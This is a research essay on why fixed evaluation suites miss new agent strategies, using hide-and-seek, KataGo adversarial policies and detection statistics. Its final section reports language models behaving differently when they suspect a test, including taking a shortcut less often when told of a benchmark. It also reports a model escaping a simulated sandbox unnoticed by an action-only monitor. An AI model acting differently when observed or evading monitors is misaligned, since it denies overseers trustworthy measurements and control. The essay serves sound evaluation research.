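| Hex and Sokoban | test positions, concept probes, edited plans | about 20 and 50 | nine Hex concepts, plans made of squares | planning from both ends of a route | people watching the decoded plan grow |
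| Diplomacy | sparse features, summaries | 25 in each run | duplicate messages | duplicate diary entries | a feature for duplicate messages, then people reading transcripts |

The score on a fixed test revealed the unforeseen strategy only for the Adaptive Agent and the football players. In both cases, the designers knew what an agent without that strategy should score. Most test scores have no such reference value, so a strange result looks like ordinary weakness.

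We can't use the table to estimate how often suites miss strategies, because it omits any that nobody noticed. To find that out, we need to work out what has to happen for a suite to register a strategy.

### Four conditions for detection

A suite registers an unforeseen strategy only if all of the following happen:

1. A checkpoint falls while the agent has the strategy.
2. Some probe gives the agent occasion to use it.
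3. The agent does use it in at least one of the sampled episodes.
4. A recorded quantity moves noticeably, or someone looks at the right episode.

Suppose a strategy lasts for $L$ episodes of training, checkpoints come every $D$ episodes, and the strategy's start has nothing to do with the timetable. The chance that a checkpoint catches it is $L/D$, or 1 if $L$ is larger than $D$. If the agent uses the strategy in a share $f$ of episodes, the chance that it stays out of all $n$ sampled episodes is $(1-f)^n$. When the second and fourth conditions hold, the chance of detection is therefore

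$$P = \min\left(1, \frac{L}{D}\right) \times \big(1 - (1-f)^n\big)$$

In an invented example, a strategy lasts for 40 million episodes and appears in 2 per cent of them. Researchers save a checkpoint every 100 million episodes and sample 100 episodes at each one. The chance that a checkpoint falls within the strategy's lifetime is 0.4. If one does, the chance that at least one sampled episode contains the strategy is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 0.87. The overall chance of sampling the strategy is the product of the two, about 35 per cent.

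That figure is generous because it assumes that a single appearance is enough for someone to notice. If the researchers record 100 episodes but watch only ten of them, the second factor drops to 0.18 and the overall chance to 7 per cent.

The formula also helps with planning. All the rows below use the same invented strategy.

| Checkpoint every | Episodes per checkpoint | Cost compared with the first row | Chance of detection |
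|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 100 | same | 35% |
| 100 million | 200 | double | 39% |
| 50 million | 100 | double | 69% |
| 50 million | 50 | same | 51% |
| 40 million | 40 | same | 55% |

Doubling the number of episodes barely helps, because suites usually miss a strategy when no checkpoint falls in the period when agents use it. Spreading the same episodes over more checkpoints helps a good deal until the spacing equals the strategy's lifetime. With closer spacing, the sample still contains only about 40 episodes from that period. Researchers can't know the lifetime of a strategy they haven't thought of, but agents in hide-and-seek went from ramp use to ramp defence in about 10 million episodes. Checkpoints 100 million episodes apart would have had roughly a one in ten chance of catching the phase between them.

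The calculation assumes that episodes are independent, but often they aren't. If the agent surfs only in certain yards, 100 episodes made up of ten repetitions in each of ten yards are more like ten independent episodes than 100. The XLand team avoided this in its hide-and-seek tournament by using a different world for each of a pairing's 1,000 episodes.

### Occasion, and what averages hide

If no probe lets an agent use the strategy, the suite cannot detect it, no matter how many checkpoints or episodes are added. OpenAI's five transfer tests had no fort for a seeker to break into, so they could not have shown a seeker surfing into one, even if run at every one of 380 million episodes.

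Statistics from ordinary play have an advantage here, because they cover whatever the agent currently does in training. But co-players can prevent a behaviour that the agent is still capable of. Once the hiders had learned to lock the ramps, the seekers had few chances to use one, so a count of ramp use would have fallen even if they still knew how. A test in a fixed yard with an unlocked ramp would have shown whether they did. A suite therefore needs ordinary games to register new behaviours and staged ones to test for behaviours that opponents now prevent.

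The fourth condition is harder to meet than it looks, because suites mostly record averages. A strategy that appears in 2 per cent of episodes moves an average by only 2 per cent of the difference between those episodes and ordinary ones. Meanwhile, the average of 100 episodes has a standard error of a tenth of the standard deviation. To move the average by two standard errors, the unusual episodes would have to differ from the others by

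$$\frac{2 \times 0.1}{0.02} = 10$$

standard deviations. Very few strategies are that extreme on a quantity somebody chose for another purpose. It makes more sense to record the highest and lowest values too, and to have a person watch the episodes that produced them. One seeker hovering at the height of a box would stand out in a list of maximum heights and disappear in a list of averages.

### Twenty-five false alarms

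The obvious response is to test more things at more checkpoints and investigate everything that changes. This runs into the opposite error. A statistical test at the 5 per cent level raises an alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed. XLand had 42 hand-made tasks and, separately, 13 checkpoints. Suppose researchers combined them and compared every task between each checkpoint and the next. That makes 42 × 12 = 504 comparisons, and if the agent never changed at all, they should expect

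$$504 \times 0.05 \approx 25$$

false alarms. These would also tend to come in pairs, because one unlucky sample at checkpoint 6 affects both the comparison with checkpoint 5 and the comparison with checkpoint 7.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent by the number of comparisons, which gives a threshold of about 0.0001. This keeps the chance of one or more false alarms to at most 5 per cent, but it also makes real changes harder to detect. Suppose a behaviour really rises from 10 to 25 of every 100 episodes between two checkpoints. A standard test gives a probability of about 0.005 that a difference that large would arise by chance, which passes the ordinary threshold but fails the corrected one. The researchers would need about 200 episodes per checkpoint for a 50 per cent chance of detecting the change.

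Repeating only the suspicious comparisons takes less computation. If the researchers run new episodes at both checkpoints for each of the 25 false alarms, only one or two should be flagged again, and the repeats add little computation to the original 504 comparisons. This addresses only sampling error, though. Neural networks also drift in real, repeatable but uninteresting ways, so someone still has to examine the comparisons that remain flagged.

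### Behaviours nobody has seen yet

Researchers often want to conclude something from an absence. If a behaviour never occurs in $n$ independent episodes, how common could it still be? The probability of missing it every time is $(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is its true rate. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 episodes without surfing, one can say with 95 per cent confidence that the agent surfs in fewer than 3 per cent of episodes. The invented strategy above, at 2 per cent, would fit that result comfortably, and it would take about 150 clean episodes to rule it out.

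The rule covers one behaviour that the researchers can recognise. For all the kinds they have not seen, there is an estimate that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, developing an idea of Alan Turing's. The probability that the next episode shows a new kind of behaviour is roughly

$$\frac{N_1}{n}$$

where $N_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. Imagine that someone sorts 100 hide-and-seek episodes by the hiders' strategy and finds 60 forts in a room, 30 forts in the open, six escapes, and four oddities that each occurred once. The estimate is 4 per cent. The reasoning is that kinds which have just made their first appearance are the best guide to those that have just failed to.

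The estimate depends on how finely the person sorts. Treating every layout of boxes as its own kind gives 100 kinds seen once and an estimate of 100 per cent, while counting only "fort" and "no fort" gives zero. Clustering does not remove this problem, because people set the number of clusters.

Both estimates also assume that the next episode comes from the same policy, co-players and tasks as the earlier ones, but a new checkpoint is a different policy. In hide-and-seek, the researchers counted no new strategy for about 270 million episodes after ramp defence. If someone had inspected all of these and applied the rule of three, they would have estimated that surfing occurred in fewer than one episode in 90 million. That bound would have been correct for the agents that played those episodes, but it would not have applied to the later seekers, which learned to surf.

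Changing the tasks undermines a statistical bound just as much. Ten thousand clean episodes in small yards provide no bound for large ones, and an adversarial opponent will not pick positions at random.

### Choosing test cases with many agents

Letting a varied group of agents choose the test cases can make a suite less dependent on its designers' imagination. In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 agents on each of four small Atari-style games. Each test case starts an agent from a particular moment in a game, and the agent fails if its episode ends within ten steps. The researchers generated candidate moments automatically and ran a group of agents from each. A case's difficulty is the share of agents that fail it, so a case that 12 of 15 agents fail has a difficulty of 0.8. A case that every agent fails scores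 0, since it may be impossible.

To keep the cases varied, the researchers sort them into a grid by how differently the agents play from that moment on and by how certain the agents are of their first move. They keep only the hardest case in each cell.

They then tried the suites on 20 other agents. Cases chosen by 15 agents produced failure rates 5 to 23 percentage points higher than cases chosen by one. In three of the four games, agents also encountered more varied situations with the grid than with a plain list of the 2,500 hardest cases. In Asterix, a game about collecting gold, a single agent made 91 per cent of all passes on the plain list, so the list largely measured that agent's strengths.

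This is decent evidence that several agents choose better tests than one does, and the benefit levels off quickly as the group grows. Ideally, though, the agents would have been more distinct. They all came from the same training method, and the researchers grouped them by score rather than by how they played.

A more serious problem for detecting unforeseen strategies is that the method discards cases no agent can pass, including those that only a new strategy could pass. In hide-and-seek before surfing appeared, for example, every seeker would have failed to reach the hiders in a yard with a closed fort and locked ramps. The method would have given that yard a difficulty of 0 and discarded it, even though the first surfing seeker would have succeeded there. Some of the rejected cases in the Atari-style games may be similar, although Betten and colleagues reasonably suspect that many are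 impossible. It would take little effort to keep the cases that no agent can pass and rerun them at later checkpoints. An agent that suddenly passes one has probably found something new.

### Rules about what should never happen

People can also search for trouble without naming a behaviour first. In *Beyond Value*, Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022) built a tool for this and tested it on an agent that plays Tug-of-War, a strategy game with two lanes. Before each 30-second wave, both players buy buildings, which produce soldiers automatically. The agent chooses its purchases by predicting two waves ahead. Those predictions are readable lists of soldiers, buildings and damage, so the researchers stored them in a database.

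Users of the tool write rules that the agent's predictions should never break. Some rules concern a single predicted state, such as that soldiers of a given type can exist only if a building produces that type. Others concern a change from one state to the next, such as that a damaged base can't regain health. A third group uses symmetry, so swapping the upper and lower lanes should swap the predictions. The tool then searches every stored prediction for violations.

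The users, who were AI researchers, found previously unknown errors in the agent's predictions, not new strategies. People can write rules only about planning they can read, so the method doesn't work on the many networks that plan in their own internal code.

Rules about what can't happen work well on recorded play. Such a rule covers every way of breaking it, including ways its author never imagined, and designers usually find it easier to list what they think is impossible than what they have overlooked. The OpenAI team believed that ramp defence would be the last stage, which implies that seekers never get into a fort while the ramps are locked. An automatic check of that rule would have flagged the first successful surf, even if nobody had heard of surfing. A rule that no object leaves the yard would have caught the hiders who pushed a ramp through the wall. Somebody would still have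 to watch the flagged episodes, and a new strategy that breaks no rule would go unnoticed.

### Opponents trained to beat a Go program

Search by a trained opponent is the most aggressive remedy and has the strongest evidence. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents solely to beat KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human, while keeping KataGo's network fixed. The opponents learned only from their own moves and used KataGo's network to predict its replies. They started against older, weaker checkpoints and moved on to stronger ones as they won.

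The first successful opponent got KataGo's network, playing without search, to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games after training with 0.13 per cent of the computing time used to train KataGo. The researchers then prohibited the premature pass and started again. The next opponent let KataGo surround a small group of its stones, then captured the whole surrounding ring because KataGo did not react to the threat in time. This opponent won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and 72 per cent when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move.

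Both opponents lose to human amateurs. Ratings would not have revealed KataGo's weakness, because it was superb against its usual opponents. A large sample of ordinary games would not have helped much either, since strong players have no reason to create the positions in which it fails.

A follow-up study, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), comes close to a direct test of fixed suites. KataGo's developers had added positions with the ring attack to its training, and the improved program never lost to the original opponent. Anyone using that opponent as a permanent probe would have concluded that the problem was solved. The researchers then trained the same opponent a little further against the new program, and its win rate rose from 0 to 92 per cent, although its method had changed only slightly.

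They also tried nine rounds in which a defender and an attacker took turns to improve. The final defender beat all eight earlier attackers, which would again look like success on a fixed suite. But a new attacker, trained separately with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing time, won 81 per cent of games against it. Most of the successful attacks were still rings, with differences in shape that human players find trivial. The old tests had therefore shown only that the program could handle those particular rings, which did not establish that it understood rings in general.

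A search that finds no weakness in a defender doesn't show that the defender has none. In three of the nine rounds, the attacker did poorly against the defender it had trained on, so those defenders looked robust. But the final attacker beat all of them, and Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had simply got stuck.

This doesn't settle how to track new strategies, for two reasons. First, the separate attacker needed about 500 days of computing on a single graphics processor to win 60 per cent of games against a moderately strong setting, which is too much to repeat at every checkpoint. Second, rewarding an opponent for winning draws out the agent's mistakes rather than its inventions. Forcing KataGo into a blunder doesn't show what it would try if left alone. One might instead reward an opponent for drawing out behaviour unlike anything on record, but someone would then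 have to define "unlike", which raises the difficulties of clustering again.

### Renewing the suite

Researchers usually add a test after discovering a new behaviour, whatever method they used to find it, and overall scores from before and after the addition are then no longer comparable. Suppose an agent averages 80 per cent on 40 old tasks, and the researchers add ten new ones on which it averages 30 per cent. Its overall score drops to 70 per cent even though the agent has not changed.

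Keeping the old tasks as a separate, frozen set keeps their combined score comparable across training when new tasks are added. To learn when the new behaviour began, the researchers must also run the new tasks on old checkpoints, which is possible only if they saved the checkpoints, the co-players and the right version of the game. Statistics are easier to add later if the researchers also stored recordings of play. If the recordings include the positions of every agent and box, the researchers can add a count of box surfing for the entire history of training in an afternoon. Without recordings, they have to replay all the games.

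A new test that exposes a weakness can also lose its value if its positions are then used for training. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from two of the newer attacks to the training data. This was sensible for the program, but those positions no longer worked as held-out tests. Tseng and colleagues needed another opponent to evaluate the program, and this one still won 56 per cent of games at a very high level of search. A suite that follows a live project will lose tests in the same way if its findings feed back into training, so it is worth keeping some tests hidden from the people in charge of training.

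### Models that suspect a test

Unlike the seekers and football players, language models often detect that they are being tested. This adds a fifth condition, that the agent must behave in the test as it would elsewhere.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, examines new models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that allow people to catch misbehaving models are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. In 96 per cent of episodes in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings.

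A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters little unless it affects behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that developers report the suspicion but not its effect. According to figures quoted there, internal readings from Mythos 5.2 connected its awareness of a test to a definite choice in 43 per cent of Anthropic's audit transcripts, up from 32 per cent for an earlier model, Opus 5. These figures don't show whether the choices became better or worse.

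In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that had a tempting shortcut, both with and without a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's rate of taking the shortcut from 34 to 7 per cent, but reduced the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment covered a single task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

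In the second study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose did, and the correct purpose and an incorrect one moved the results in opposite directions. The two studies may agree despite appearing to conflict, because a line about measuring "agent behaviour" also tells the model the purpose. What the model believes the test measures seems to matter more than whether it suspects a test.

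For a suite that runs across training, the danger is that suspicion changes from one checkpoint to the next. Take the two rates for Fable 5.2 and an invented pair of checkpoints. At the first, the model recognises the purpose of the test in 10 per cent of episodes, and at the second in 90 per cent. Its measured rate of shortcuts would be

$$0.9 \times 34\% + 0.1 \times 7\% \approx 31\%$$

at the first checkpoint and

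$$0.1 \times 34\% + 0.9 \times 7\% \approx 10\%$$

at the second. The graph would show a model losing a bad habit, when all it had learned was to recognise the test.

Running every probe in two versions, with and without a hint about its purpose, would at least show when this sensitivity appears. It can't show how the model behaves when it isn't treating the task as a test, since even the version without a hint may look like one. Comparison with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, is better where records of that use exist. The Diplomacy study largely avoided the problem by taking its transcripts from the training games, so the agent had no separate test to recognise.

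That study depended entirely on what the agent wrote down, and AISI's other results are discouraging on this point. The same news article reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas the previous best was about six minutes. AISI also told models to break out of a simulated sandbox (a closed-off environment) while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45 per cent of its attempts, against less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of episodes, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all episodes. Because the models were following instructions, this measures what they can do rather than what they are inclined to do. But a monitor that sees only actions works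 much like a behavioural statistic, and in those episodes it failed to flag the escapes even though it had access to the actions involved.
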